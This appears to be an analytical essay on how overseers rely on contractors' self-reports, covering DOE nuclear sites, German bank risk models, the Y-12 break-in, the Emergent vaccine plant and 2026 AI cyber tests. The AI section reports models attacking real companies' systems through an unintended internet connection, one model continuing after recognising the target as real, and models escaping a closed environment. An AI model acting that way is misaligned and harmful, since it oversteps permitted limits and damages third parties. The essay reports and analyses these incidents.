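The DOE Office of Enterprise Assessments' *Independent Assessment of U.S. Department of Energy Contractors' Management of Safety Issues* (2024) is an earlier and much larger study that looked at individual issues. Between the 2019 and 2023 fiscal years, experts from an office outside the department's chain of line management visited nine contractors that ran high-hazard nuclear facilities and reviewed how they had handled 3,898 issues. They judged that the contractors had managed 25 percent of the issues inadequately. These tended to be the more complex issues, or near misses to something serious.

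Many failures began when staff ranked a problem too low. At one contractor, a falling object could have killed someone. The contractor ranked this near miss as less significant than its own procedures required, so its staff used a less rigorous method to find the cause. In the next three months, two more objects fell that could have killed someone. The assessors concluded that correct ranking and timely action after the first incident could have prevented both. In other cases, staff recorded hundreds of breaches of requirements as optional improvements or suggestions, so nobody had to resolve them.

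Contractors also often corrected a problem without asking why it had occurred. Eight of the nine determined the causes of 1 to 23 percent of the issues reviewed. At two sites, problems with fire protection systems stayed unresolved for more than ten years.

The assessors sampled only issues that the contractors had already recorded, so the 25 percent measures how often contractors mishandled known deficiencies and excludes any that nobody had entered. The same limit applies to a more favourable finding, that the contractors had identified about 80 percent or more of their issues themselves. In the invented example, Contractor B could have identified all 10 of its recorded deficiencies itself and scored 100 percent, even though 30 others were missing from the record.

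Some findings suggest that contractors miss or omit deficiencies. At five of the nine, workers below supervisor level, who are closest to the equipment, had identified none or only a small portion of the issues. A review that the Los Alamos contractor commissioned of its own system in 2023 found that staff were reluctant to enter issues and that managers pressed for low significance ratings.

Fees could give contractors a reason to do better, but GAO found no evidence that any of the three sites had reduced a contractor's fee because its assurance system performed poorly in fiscal years 2022 to 2024. At Los Alamos, the fee category that included the system was worth about $278,000 in 2022, under a contract that brought the company roughly $219 million a year. The site's 2023 fee documents listed improved participation in the system as a strength, although the contractor concluded in its own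 review that year that its management had not adequately embraced the system.

Officials told GAO that contractors have an interest in presenting favourable metrics and may leave out unfavourable ones. Officials at one field office had seen a contractor rate an issue as less significant than they thought it was, which let the company avoid attention and a deeper analysis. They had also seen another contractor rate an issue too high and, in their view, waste resources on it. These examples do not show how often contractors deliberately underrate issues.

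### Banks that estimate their own risk

Nobody knows the true number of deficiencies at a nuclear site, so it is hard to prove that a company underreports them to avoid the cost of reporting. Bank regulation provides a cleaner test because it is easy to verify whether a borrower has defaulted.

Regulators require banks to fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses if borrowers fail to repay. Capital is expensive, so banks prefer to hold less. Under the Basel II rules, which Germany introduced in 2007, a bank could choose between two approaches. The standard approach gave nearly all unsecured loans to companies the same risk weight, however risky the borrower. In the alternative, the bank used its own models to estimate each borrower's probability of default within the next year, and a lower estimate meant less capital. Supervisors had to approve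 the models before banks could use them to calculate capital.

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, studied what happened to the estimates. Only 45 of the 1,603 German banks in their data chose the model-based approach, but these were the largest and made about half of the loans. They adopted it one portfolio at a time, as supervisors approved each set of models. For several years, each bank's capital requirement depended on its own estimates for some loans but not for others, though it had to estimate default probabilities for both.

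This let the economists compare two banks lending to the same company in the same year. Both banks estimated the chance that the company would default, but only one bank's estimate affected its capital requirement, because the other bank's loan was in a portfolio still awaiting approval. The estimates that affected capital requirements were 22 to 29 percent lower, which reduced the required capital for a typical borrower by 12.5 to 17.5 percent.

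The banks also underestimated how often borrowers would default. In an earlier version of the study, Behn and colleagues put the shortfall at 0.5 to 1 percentage points. In the 2021 version, they made a rough calculation that capital requirements for the model-based loans would have risen by €34.7 billion, or 76 percent, if regulators had used actual default rates instead.

Behn and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that the banks simply misjudged their borrowers. The banks' estimates did not have the same downward bias for loans where the estimates had no effect on capital requirements. Interest rates on the model-based loans were similar or higher, which suggests that the banks knew about the risk and charged for it. The underestimates were also largest where a bank had the most to gain, for example when it was short of capital.

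The gap was wider for loans that banks made after the reform. When an existing loan moved to the new approach, the bank's estimate did not change significantly, so there is no sign that staff simply marked the numbers down. Behn and colleagues do not accuse the banks of fraud. They compare the result to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it. A bank can choose among many defensible models, and over time it may favour those that produce low numbers, even if nobody enters a false figure. Supervisors had examined and approved these models, but this did not prevent the bias.

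The findings cover only large banks in one country and loans of at least €1.5 million, and the data end in 2012. The economists had to infer the interest rates from other records. They acknowledge that other interpretations are possible, and they did not weigh the loss of capital against benefits such as additional lending. The later Basel III rules limit how far a bank can use its models to reduce its capital.

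The study points to independent ratings as a possible remedy. The effect was weaker for the roughly 0.1 percent of companies that had a credit rating from an outside agency. Behn and colleagues suggest that banks hesitated to report a low risk when the supervisor had an independent figure to compare it with.

Supervisors of hazardous work rarely have such a benchmark. If a company can also choose which results to disclose, as AI developers often can, outsiders may have nothing to compare its claims with.

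### When self-reports are worth relying on

Despite these weaknesses, no overseer could do without self-reports. In the 2024 fiscal year, the contractor at Hanford identified 2,734 issues, while the federal field office tracked 346 for the same company. The clean-up office at headquarters tracked 64 across all its sites in 2024 and 2025 combined. These figures may not cover the same kinds of issues, but the contractor's staff are at the equipment every day and notice far more than officials could.

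Sometimes a contractor reports a problem and the overseer loses track of it. Idaho's contractor said it had entered its 15 radiological events in the department's tracking system for noncompliance, and the field office said it had included them in a quarterly report to headquarters. But according to GAO, headquarters officials were unaware of the events, and their own list of issues for those two years included none from Idaho.

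There is also a strong argument against responding harshly to what contractors admit. If every report brings inspectors, extra work or a smaller fee, managers will learn to record less. The overseer then loses information, and the company may not fix the problems it leaves unrecorded. The evidence for this effect at nuclear sites is indirect. The Los Alamos review found reluctance to enter issues, but GAO's account does not attribute this to fear of the department.

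Other agencies' experience suggests that a high count of recorded issues need not be a bad sign. After discussions with the Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and NASA, the DOE Office of Enterprise Assessments reported that these agencies had a much lower threshold for recording an issue than the department did, and so found, corrected or tracked substantially more of them. They also usually finished analysing causes within two months, whereas the department's contractors often took from several months to over a year.

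An overseer can encourage candour by penalising unreliable information instead of bad news. The department's clean-up contracts already allow officials to withhold payment if a shortcoming in one of a contractor's other business systems materially affects their ability to rely on the information it produces. GAO suggested that the department could consider similar clauses for assurance systems. Contractor A would then lose nothing by reporting 40 deficiencies, while B would risk part of its payment for leaving out 30. Such a clause only works if officials can discover the omitted deficiencies.

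They can do so by choosing some inspections without regard to the reports. Suppose each of the invented plants has 400 safeguards, of which 40 are deficient. The overseer uses the same 50 inspections as before, but picks 25 safeguards at random at each plant. On average it finds two or three deficient ones at each and looks them up in the contractor's records. A's records will include all of them, while B's will omit about three in four. If only a quarter of the deficiencies that inspectors find are among the 10 B reported, then B probably has about 40 deficiencies, since 10 ÷ 0.25 = 40.

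One round of inspections would find too few deficiencies for a precise estimate, so the overseer would have to combine several rounds. The estimate will be too low if B reports the obvious deficiencies and omits those that inspectors would struggle to find.

The Office of Enterprise Assessments recommends that contractors and federal field offices periodically review representative samples of issues in high-risk areas. These reviews can show whether the contractor ranked and closed its recorded issues properly. An overseer also needs to inspect the plant, because only an inspection can reveal issues the contractor never recorded.

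Reports are also more useful when contractors use the same terms. At Idaho and Los Alamos, the contractor and the field office rank issues on different scales, which makes their figures hard to compare. Hanford's field office introduced common significance levels for its contractors in 2022. Officials said agreeing on the levels had been difficult, but they could now follow trends across the site.

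The department accepted all four of GAO's recommendations, which include defining an effective assurance system and setting consequences for contractors that fall short, but GAO lists all four as open. Finding enough people to check the contractors' work may be the harder problem. The clean-up office's staff fell from 1,272 to 856 between fiscal years 2023 and 2025, and at the end of that period 62 percent of the positions that the Los Alamos field office needed were vacant. In August 2025, Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025) reported a warning from the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board that changes at the department could leave its managers less aware of safety issues. Officials in the clean-up office told GAO that, with so few staff, they expect to rely more on the contractors' assurance systems.

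## How responsibility becomes unclear between regulator and contractors

A report that a safeguard has failed is useful only if someone who reads it is responsible for acting on it. When a regulator shares the work with several private companies, each organization may have some reason to think another is responsible.

The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the "problem of many hands" in a 1980 article on the moral responsibility of public officials. Many officials contribute to a government's decisions in many ways, so it is hard even in principle to say who is responsible for the result. Holding the person at the top responsible for everything ignores subordinates who knew or did more, while holding the organisation responsible as a whole may leave no individual accountable. Thompson preferred to judge each official individually, by asking whether the person's acts or omissions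 contributed to the outcome and whether the person had acted in ignorance or under compulsion.

Contracting makes these questions harder, because the people involved have different employers and the terms of a contract limit what one party can demand of another. In the brake example, suppose that the manufacturer's test rig needs regular calibration. The duty to check it could go missing in three ways:

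- Nobody holds the duty. The agency's rules and the manufacturer's procedures both cover the brake and never mention the rig.
- Each party thinks the other holds it. The agency assumes that the manufacturer checks its own rig, while the manufacturer assumes that the agency's inspector does.
- The party that holds the duty believes it may not act. An inspector notices that the rig is out of calibration and has the authority to stop the tests, but thinks that the agency's policy of delegation forbids it.

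If nobody has the duty, the agency has to assign it. If the agency and the contractor each rely on the other, they have to compare their assumptions before the test. If an inspector knows about a fault but feels barred from acting on it, more information will not help, but a clear statement of the inspector's authority might.

Sharing a duty is not always a mistake, because two checks can catch more than one. Suppose one inspector misses 10 percent of faults. If a second inspector is equally careful and works independently, the share of faults that both miss is

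0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01

or 1 percent. But each may relax because the other is also checking. If each then misses 40 percent, the share that both miss is

0.40 × 0.40 = 0.16

or 16 percent, which is worse than one careful inspector. With these invented numbers, the second inspector stops helping once each misses more than about 32 percent, since 0.32 × 0.32 is roughly 0.10.

### The break-in at Y-12

The Y-12 National Security Complex in Tennessee processes and stores uranium for American nuclear weapons. It had a long-standing reputation as one of the most secure sites in the country and planned to spend about $150 million on security in fiscal year 2012. In the early hours of 28 July 2012, three people cut through three fences around the building that holds its highly enriched uranium and defaced the outside. ExchangeMonitor's *HSS Report Reveals Details About Y-12 Security Breach* (2014) describes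 them as elderly peace activists.

The Energy Department inspector general's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) drew on interviews with guards, managers and federal officials within weeks of the breach. It found that several alarms went off, but nobody promptly sent a guard to look. An officer inside the building checked the area with a movable camera, which the rules did not allow for this purpose, and missed the intruders although they were in the picture. Another officer silenced an alarm without looking out. Guards who heard hammering on the wall took it for maintenance work. The first officer to drive up stayed in his vehicle to answer a supervisor's call and noticed the intruders only when they came over to surrender.

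More alert guards might have stopped the intruders with the same equipment, but it had been in poor condition for months, and maintaining it was not their employer's job. B&W Technical Services Y-12 operated the site, including the cameras and alarms and their testing, under a contract with the NNSA, the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency. WSI-Oak Ridge supplied and trained the guards under a separate contract. Each company answered to the NNSA for its own part of the security.

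A fixed camera that covered the intruders' point of entry had been out of service for about six months. Y-12 classed its cameras as "security significant" rather than "critical", so repairs could wait. The department required work on critical equipment to begin within 24 hours, but the NNSA's policy set no time limit. A senior contractor official told the inspector general that Y-12 repaired critical items within five to ten days, but later acknowledged this was a goal, not a requirement.

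Another security device had a feature that would probably have detected the intruders as soon as they entered the fenced zone, but the feature was not working. The rules required periodic tests, and staff had checked only that the device sent a signal. Neither the security staff nor the maintenance staff knew how long the feature had been out of service.

Instead of repairing equipment, the site relied on compensatory measures, such as sending an officer to look when an alarm sounded and no camera could show the cause. WSI's guards therefore had to make up for B&W's broken equipment. This was hard to do because nobody told them about outages when they came on duty. They said they often found out only when they tried to use the equipment.

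Contractor and federal officials both received a daily report of all the degraded equipment, but neither group assessed whether the combined outages left part of the site exposed. The inspector general faulted both for this but did not say that either one had a duty to make that assessment, and possibly neither did.

The guards may have reacted to the hammering as they did because each contractor thought the other was telling the guards about maintenance work, but the evidence does not establish this. The guards said that maintenance workers often turned up outside the building without warning, even at night. The office that supervised the plant's shifts replied that there was an established process for approving such work, involving both contractors. The inspector general could not reconcile the two accounts.

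The two companies had also disagreed about an $85 million programme to improve the site's security. WSI raised many concerns about the new equipment and in some cases recommended a delay. A joint working group judged several of the issues significant for security. B&W's project manager decided that many of them did not affect the protection of the site's nuclear materials and could be addressed later as enhancements. After the break-in, he could not say exactly how many the company had dealt with.

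### "Eyes on, hands off"

Federal officials at Y-12 knew about the growing repair backlog. When the inspector general asked why they had not acted, they said they could no longer intervene because the NNSA now governed its contractors through contractor assurance systems. They believed they could not press for a repair as long as the contractor had identified the fault and put a compensatory measure in place. One official reported being told not to evaluate how the contractors did their work, but to focus on whether they accomplished the mission.

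Officials at Y-12 called this approach "eyes on, hands off", according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *National Nuclear Security Administration Contractor Governance* (2013). The audit treats the ban on intervening as the officials' perception, and there is good reason to doubt that the policy required it. The NNSA had said that it would continue to check individual operations in nuclear and other high-hazard work, including the kind that Y-12 did. At Pantex, another NNSA weapons plant, compensatory measures needed federal approval. The auditors also found no material problems with how the Nevada site had set up its assurance system.

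The officials at Y-12 therefore probably had more authority than they thought. But if a superior had told them to keep out, their belief was not simply a mistake. On Thompson's approach, an order makes the person who follows it less responsible and the person who gave it more responsible. The inspector general did not identify who gave the instruction, and recommended that the NNSA clarify its field office's authority.

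The NNSA's headquarters had also contributed to the conditions at the site. In December 2011 it told Y-12 to plan for less security funding, citing mainly changes in the site's size and better technology. WSI responded by ending nightly patrols of the interior and reducing roving patrols. Meanwhile B&W's maintenance workers had to install the new security equipment as well as repair the old, without any extra staff. ExchangeMonitor reports that headquarters had recommended fewer alarm technicians when officials at Y-12 had asked for more. When the repairs fell behind, B&W could blame the NNSA's budget, while the NNSA could blame B&W for failing in its duty to maintain the equipment.

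Senior officials elsewhere had little reason to suspect any of this. The site office's quarterly reports had described the guards and the security systems favourably since at least 2010. Senior NNSA officials said that these reports relied on the contractors' self-assessments, and the NNSA's own high ratings relied on the quarterly reports. Two federal offices could thus repeat a contractor's favourable assessment of itself, making it look like three separate assessments. In June 2011 the NNSA formally affirmed that Y-12's assurance system fully met its expectations.

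A task force that the NNSA's administrator set up after the break-in concluded that the agency relied "overwhelmingly upon Federal staff simply reviewing contractor-provided data". In its defence, the NNSA pointed to a May 2012 assessment by another part of the department, which had found a high probability that the site would detect intruders. The inspector general did not dispute the finding but noted that it covered only the alarm system. The alarms went off on the night of the break-in, so the assessment may well have been right about them, but it had not examined whether anyone would respond properly.

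### The leaked knowledge test

A month after the break-in, the department's Office of Health, Safety and Security (HSS) began a full inspection of Y-12's security. It planned to give a sample of the guards a knowledge test on 30 August. At about 11 p.m. the night before, an HSS inspector found a copy of the test in the patrol vehicle of the WSI official escorting him.

The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012) traced the leak. HSS had emailed the test to B&W and the NNSA's field office to check for accuracy. It encrypted the message and sent it only to "trusted agents", the people it had chosen to handle the material. B&W forwarded it to a WSI manager, who sent it on to two officers. None of the three was a trusted agent. One of the officers returned comments, then emailed the questions to the shift captains to help them prepare their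 staff. The captains passed the test, with the answers, to lieutenants and ordinary officers, the people whose knowledge HSS wanted to measure.

Everyone at WSI denied any intention to cheat. The inspector general had no direct evidence to the contrary but doubted them, partly because the document was clearly headed as a test. The officer who emailed it to the captains had also warned that it would not be a good idea for a guard to have the questions in hand during an audit. WSI later gave B&W two versions of the email, one without the warning. The officer said the omission was an accident, and the inspector general could not determine whether it was. WSI dismissed the officer.

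B&W had the test because the government had few people who could check it. The federal security official at Y-12 who received a copy said it was not his role to comment. He also claimed to know too little about the local security procedures, according to *Nuclear Security*, the inspector general's testimony to Congress (Friedman, 2013). HSS officials said federal staff at many other sites also lacked the necessary knowledge, and that under "eyes on, hands off" they had to send such tests to the contractors. As a result, a senior contractor representative reviewed a test of the contractor's own performance.

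The official's two explanations support each other. An official whose role does not include judging how the guards work has little reason to learn their procedures, and without that knowledge, leaving the judgment to someone else seems reasonable. A policy about who may intervene can therefore erode the expertise officials would need to intervene.

The NNSA did not accept that its governance system had contributed to the leak. It concluded that a contractor official had abused the position of trusted agent and asked the inspector general to revise the recommendation on contractor assurance accordingly. The inspector general agreed that controls had broken down at the contractor but left the recommendation unchanged, arguing that federal officials' lack of knowledge and involvement had made it necessary to give the contractor the test.

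Both explanations can be true. A more careful official at B&W would have stopped the leak, and a better-informed federal official would have needed less help from B&W. The NNSA's explanation was convenient for the agency because it made the contractor solely responsible for the fault and for fixing it. But the inspector general's explanation does not show that a federal reviewer would have kept the test secret. A federal official could have made the same mistake, though with less to gain from it, because the email that distributed the test contained no specific instructions for protecting it and the department's order on trusted agents did not mention knowledge tests.

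On 31 August B&W formally required WSI to correct the problems that had led to the leak, although B&W itself had forwarded the test to a manager who was not authorized to see it.

### What changed at Y-12

Within a day of the break-in, Y-12 had reclassified its cameras as critical and begun repairs, though one repaired camera failed again within days. The NNSA transferred the guards' contract to B&W, so that one company managed both the guards and the equipment. It also sent B&W a letter demanding to know why it should not terminate the company's contract. Officials planned new guidance on compensatory measures, and the field office thought such measures should require federal approval, as at Pantex. HSS began sending test material in emails that recipients could not forward.

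In December 2012 an NNSA official said the agency would overhaul how it governed contractors. Friedman told Congress that a new contract to manage Y-12 and Pantex together would also put the guards under the company that ran the sites.

A single contractor cannot blame another for a broken camera, and it has to weigh the cost of repairing the camera against the cost of a patrol to replace it. But merging the contracts removed an independent source of criticism. WSI could complain to the NNSA about B&W's plans for new equipment when it was a separate contractor, but as B&W's subcontractor it would have been complaining about its own customer. An overseer that merges two contracts to make responsibility clearer should expect to hear less about disagreements, and needs its own staff to look for them.

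The merger also did not change the federal officials' belief that they could not intervene. To change that belief, the NNSA had to tell them what they were allowed to do and make sure they knew enough to do it. The inspector general's reports date from the months after the break-in, so they describe more plans than results. A decade later, however, the field office for Y-12 and Pantex was willing to give a contractor's assurance system a very poor score.

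In 2011, the inspector general had proposed the more radical option of having the department employ the guards itself. At the time, the department had nearly 4,000 contractor guards, who cost almost $700 million a year under at least 25 separate contract instruments. Using federal guards would have reduced the number of companies involved, but the department would still have needed someone to maintain the cameras.

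### AI tests that reached real companies

In 2026, responsibility became similarly unclear between AI developers and Irregular, a Tel Aviv company that tested their models. Irregular builds simulated computer networks and measures how well AI models can attack them. It has about 35 employees, according to StartupCafe's *Un startup din Israel, în centrul incidentelor de securitate cibernetică*. Models often run with reduced safeguards in these tests, so the public depends heavily on the test environment being isolated.

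In some of Irregular's tests, an environment that was meant to be isolated had an unintended connection to the internet, and models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google gained access to the systems of real companies. These cases are separate from the attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's models broke out of a closed environment by themselves.

Anthropic was the first of the four to disclose its cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes three incidents, the earliest from April, to a "misunderstanding" with Irregular. Anthropic's instructions had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access. Anthropic says that both companies could have reviewed the test records more thoroughly, and that checking the connections beforehand would have helped reveal the problem sooner. It decided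 to approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone".

Irregular published its own account, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, in mid-August, after its customers had begun to disclose their cases. Irregular says its engineers had given a fictional target company a name they believed no real organisation used. The name matched a real internet domain, which Irregular attributes to "human oversight", and some models attacked that domain instead. Irregular describes the internet access as unintentional. It plans to document each test's setup and assumptions more clearly with customers to prevent misunderstandings.

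It is unclear what kind of mistake the two companies made. A misunderstanding suggests that they had different ideas about whether the environment would have internet access. But Anthropic also says that neither company knew about the faulty configuration, which suggests that both believed the environment was closed and neither checked. In that case, each may have relied on the other to check, or nobody may have been responsible for checking. Irregular adds that some tests need controlled internet access to be realistic, so a customer could not safely assume that every environment was closed.

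OpenAI (2026) blamed a misconfiguration in the test environment and said it would review how it and outside testers agree on isolation, monitoring and when to stop a test. Meta also blamed the test environment, attributing its incident to a misconfiguration by Irregular, according to *Meta AI model accesses internet to hack into a company* (Pardesi and Dey, 2026). Irregular replied that this was the same problem Anthropic had already disclosed.

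Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a test in May. In Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), Heather Adkins, Google's vice-president of security engineering, said that Google had made sure the companies knew and had worked with its testing partner to adjust the procedures. Google did not consider the episode misalignment (behaviour that departs from what a developer intends) and said that the model had stopped once it determined that the systems belonged to real companies.

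An open connection explains how the models reached real systems, but not fully what they did there. In one of Anthropic's incidents, an older Claude model continued the attack after identifying the target as real in its written reasoning, though Anthropic calls the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. Irregular was responsible for at least part of the environment and Anthropic had trained the model, so a full account of the fault has to cover both. Each company has some interest in emphasising the other's part. Anthropic nevertheless criticised its models' conduct as well as the setup. Irregular wrote that the incident revealed nothing particularly notable about any specific model.

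Responsibility was clearer in a test that UK AISI, the British institute, ran itself. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access so that models could download tools, as a human attacker would. On 28 July, three days after the test began, its security monitoring detected unusual activity, which staff contained within about an hour. OpenAI says the institute identified 19 events outside the permitted limits, two involving an OpenAI model and the rest a model from another developer. The institute acknowledged that it had not told the models exactly how they could use the internet, and that this may have contributed. Being a public body did not prevent the institute's mistake, but because it had set the limits, opened the connection and watched the results itself, nobody had to work out who should intervene.

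The table sets out who did what in these tests, as far as the companies and news reports have made it public.

| Models tested | Who designed the test | Who ran it | Who had to contain it | Who told the public, in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's, in three incidents from April onwards | Irregular built the environment, and Anthropic's instructions said it had no internet access | Anthropic and Irregular; exact division unknown | Unclear; Anthropic says both companies could have done more | Anthropic, 30 July |
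| OpenAI's; test date unknown | Irregular | Irregular | Irregular, apparently; OpenAI's own duties unknown | OpenAI, 4 August |
| Meta's; test date unknown | Irregular, apparently | Irregular | Irregular, on Meta's account; Meta's own duties unknown | Meta, 5 August |
| Google's, in May | Irregular | Irregular | Irregular, apparently; Google's own duties unknown | The Wall Street Journal, then Google, 18 September |
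| OpenAI's and another developer's, in late July | UK AISI set the limits; builder of the simulated networks unknown | UK AISI | UK AISI | UK AISI and OpenAI, by 4 August |

Most of the gaps are in the containment column. Meta and OpenAI said what had gone wrong in the environment, but neither has published the terms that would show what its own staff had to check, so outsiders cannot tell whether Irregular broke an agreement or the agreement never covered the problem.

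### Who had to tell whom

Judging by the published dates, Anthropic's review appears to have exposed the fault for Irregular's other customers. Anthropic began examining its old test records on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. It found the three incidents by the next day and notified Irregular on 27 July. Irregular notified OpenAI on 29 July and says it informed all the relevant developers in late July. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of the month had not noticed the intrusions themselves.

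Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argues that the episodes' common cause changes how we should interpret them. If four developers had separately lost control of their models, that would raise alarm about what the models can do, whereas one badly configured environment is a problem of managing a supplier. This seems right about the cause, but it is less reassuring than it sounds, because four large customers relied on the same small company's environment and none of them detected the fault for weeks or months. Having more customers does not add scrutiny if each assumes that the supplier has done the checking.

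Specialists disagree about how basic the failure was. In Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy treats keeping models off the internet as basic control. Matt Fredrikson, who heads the testing company Gray Swan, suggests that even a company that follows every best practice probably needs new ones. Irregular says the incidents were hard to spot because they occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually late in a run, and because the records of a hacking test are full of suspicious activity even when nothing is wrong. Those difficulties are a better excuse for slow detection than for failing to check the connection before the test.

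No common rule settled who had to inform the public. Google said nothing publicly about its incidents until the Wall Street Journal reported them, seven weeks after Anthropic's disclosure. Financial Express' *How Google Gemini hacked 3 companies during AI safety tests* reports that Google chose not to disclose them because its safety measures had worked. According to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*, a Google spokesperson said the company had notified authorities but did not say which ones or when.

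Google's reason has some force, since its model stopped by itself and the company reports no damage. But the fault was in a shared environment, so it also concerned every other customer and anyone whose systems the models might have reached. Whether one company's model stopped in time is weak evidence about the danger to them. Freedman and Hadfield, who support licensing independent bodies to verify developers' safety, warned on 8 August in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (2026) that the public could not know what companies were not telling it. If Irregular's dates are right, Google had known about its own incidents for more than a week by then.

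The total number of incidents is also unknown. Irregular traces the problem to a single test scenario, while Anthropic reports three incidents in three different fictional scenarios. *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (Blaze Media, 2026) reports that Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, accused Irregular of ambiguous language that made several compromises sound like one. In early August, Irregular declined to say whether the problem had affected any other clients, according to *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026).

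Anthropic's decision to treat the fixes as its own responsibility is a sensible way to prevent a repeat, because if each company acts as though nobody else will check, both keep checking. It also follows the engineering practice of blameless review, in which people describe their mistakes freely because the purpose is to repair the system, not to punish anyone. But a blameless review does not establish who should compensate an organisation whose data a model has taken. Irregular, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta did not answer when Martin asked whether any of the affected organisations were considering legal action and whether law enforcement had contacted the companies.

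## Why regulators tolerate lapses they know about

Even when everyone agrees who is responsible for a fault, the regulator may let the work continue. Suppose a transport agency learns that a manufacturer has been skipping a step in its tests of a new brake. The agency can suspend the tests, but the manufacturer owns the only test rig, so no train with the new brake could enter service until they resumed. The agency has to decide whether the skipped step is dangerous enough to justify the delay.

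### A simple model of the decision to halt

The following model is an illustration, with invented numbers. An overseer halts the work only if

p × H > S

where p is the added chance of an accident because of the lapse, H is the cost of the accident and S is the cost of losing the service. Let H be 1,000 and S be 50, in millions of dollars. The overseer then tolerates any lapse that adds less than 50 / 1,000, or 5 percent, to the chance of an accident. If another company could take over quickly, S might fall to 5 and the threshold to 0.5 percent. The overseer without a substitute puts up with ten times the risk.

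The contractor can make the same calculation. If it knows that S is 50, it can save money on safeguards until it has added almost 5 percent to the risk, with little fear that the overseer will halt the work. Having a substitute available therefore restrains the contractor even if the overseer never uses it.

Besides halting the work or ignoring the lapse, real overseers can fine the contractor, withhold part of its fee or stop only the most dangerous task. After the first 737 MAX crash, for instance, the FAA ordered new cockpit procedures but left the aircraft flying. Suppose a lapse adds 4 percent to the risk, which is too little to justify a halt. If a penalty costs the overseer 2 to impose and leads the contractor to halve the added risk, it still prevents an expected loss of 20.

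The sum also changes when the two parties deal with each other for years. Suppose a lapse adds 3 percent to the risk each year, and that repairing it would mean stopping the service once, at a cost of 50. In any single year the expected loss is only 30, so the overseer waits. Over ten years, the chance of at least one accident is

1 − 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.26

and the expected loss is about 260, roughly five times the cost of the repair. An overseer that looks only one year ahead may never order it.

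A regulator's response also affects its reputation with other contractors. A halt that does more harm than good at one plant may still be worthwhile if it leads other contractors to fix their own faults, but a harsh response to a self-reported fault may also teach them to hide faults.

The most serious difficulty is that nobody observes p directly. An overseer that believes p is 3 percent when it is really 8 percent will tolerate an expected loss of 80 to avoid a loss of 50. The contractor often supplies the evidence for the estimate, and such estimates can be too low, as when large German banks underestimated their borrowers' risk of default. Officials may also exaggerate S, because the public will blame them at once for a halt, whereas the accident may never happen.

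### What officials knew about the Bayview vaccine plant

In 2020 the US government relied on Emergent BioSolutions' Bayview plant in Baltimore to make the active ingredients for two Covid-19 vaccines, Johnson & Johnson's and AstraZeneca's. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulated the plant. Its government customer was the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), part of the health department.

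Both agencies knew early on that the plant had serious problems. The table follows the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis' *The Coronavirus Vaccine Manufacturing Failures of Emergent BioSolutions* (2022), a congressional staff report that draws on inspection findings and company emails. "Good manufacturing practice" means the minimum standards that the FDA enforces.

| When | What officials knew | What they did |
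|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | BARDA found "substantial evidence" of breaches of good manufacturing practice. The FDA found untrained staff and weak barriers against contamination and mix-ups. | In May, the government awarded Emergent a $628 million contract. |
| June–July 2020 | The FDA did not consider the plant ready for commercial work. BARDA made three "critical" findings, one of them on microbial contamination. | The government added $30 million to reserve more capacity, and commercial production began. |
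| September 2020 | The FDA found that the plant still did not comply. | The FDA made recommendations. |
| February 2021 | The FDA again found that the plant did not comply. | The FDA allowed Emergent some leniency. |
| March–April 2021 | Emergent disclosed that one vaccine had contaminated the other. | The government ended AstraZeneca production at Bayview, paused Johnson & Johnson's and withheld payments. |
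| June–July 2021 | The FDA raised ten concerns in June and five in July. | The FDA did not object to a restart. |

Not everyone in government knew all of this. Robert Kadlec, the assistant health secretary for preparedness, told investigators that nobody had told him about the April findings before the contract award, or about the audits that summer. When they showed him the findings, he called them "kind of a big deal", according to the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis' *Chairs Clyburn, Maloney Reveal that Quality Failures by Emergent BioSolutions* (2022). If he is right, he did not choose to tolerate the lapses, because he had not been told about them.

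Emergent also hid some of the evidence. About an hour before FDA inspectors toured the plant in February 2021, employees removed bright yellow tags marking a possible quality problem from two containers of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine ingredient. Staff put the tags back that evening. A consultant hired by Emergent wrote that the tags were removed "to avoid drawing attention" to the containers. The FDA still found the plant out of compliance, but it was deciding how lenient to be without all the evidence.

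### How many doses Emergent lost

Both companies' vaccines had problems at Bayview even before the cross-contamination. Between July 2020 and April 2021, Emergent aborted or rejected a third of AstraZeneca's commercial batches. AstraZeneca sent its own staff to help in November 2020, and they traced the persistent microbes partly to poor cleaning. Johnson & Johnson's testing first produced the abnormal result that exposed the cross-contamination, but the company had also gone ahead with Emergent after its own compliance director warned of the firm's limited experience.

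By the April 2021 pause, Bayview had made enough ingredient for roughly 480 million doses. Enough for about 240 million was discarded because of poor quality control, and enough for another 60 million expired in quarantine. The FDA eventually released enough for about 180 million after tests showed it was safe. *Emergent BioSolutions discarded ingredients for 400 million COVID-19 vaccines, probe finds* (Bruggeman and Pezenik, 2022) specifies that these totals measure ingredient, not finished vials.

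The restart was a complete failure. Between August 2021 and February 2022, Emergent made 15 more batches for Johnson & Johnson, enough for about 225 million doses, and none proved usable. Johnson & Johnson had lost six of the batches by May 2022. It wrote off the rest that summer, after one failed inspection. The total loss was therefore

240 + 60 + 90 + 135 = 525 million doses

Emergent and US officials had earlier disclosed a loss of 85 million doses, according to Fierce Pharma's *Emergent destroyed up to 400M COVID-19 vaccines, far more than previously known*.

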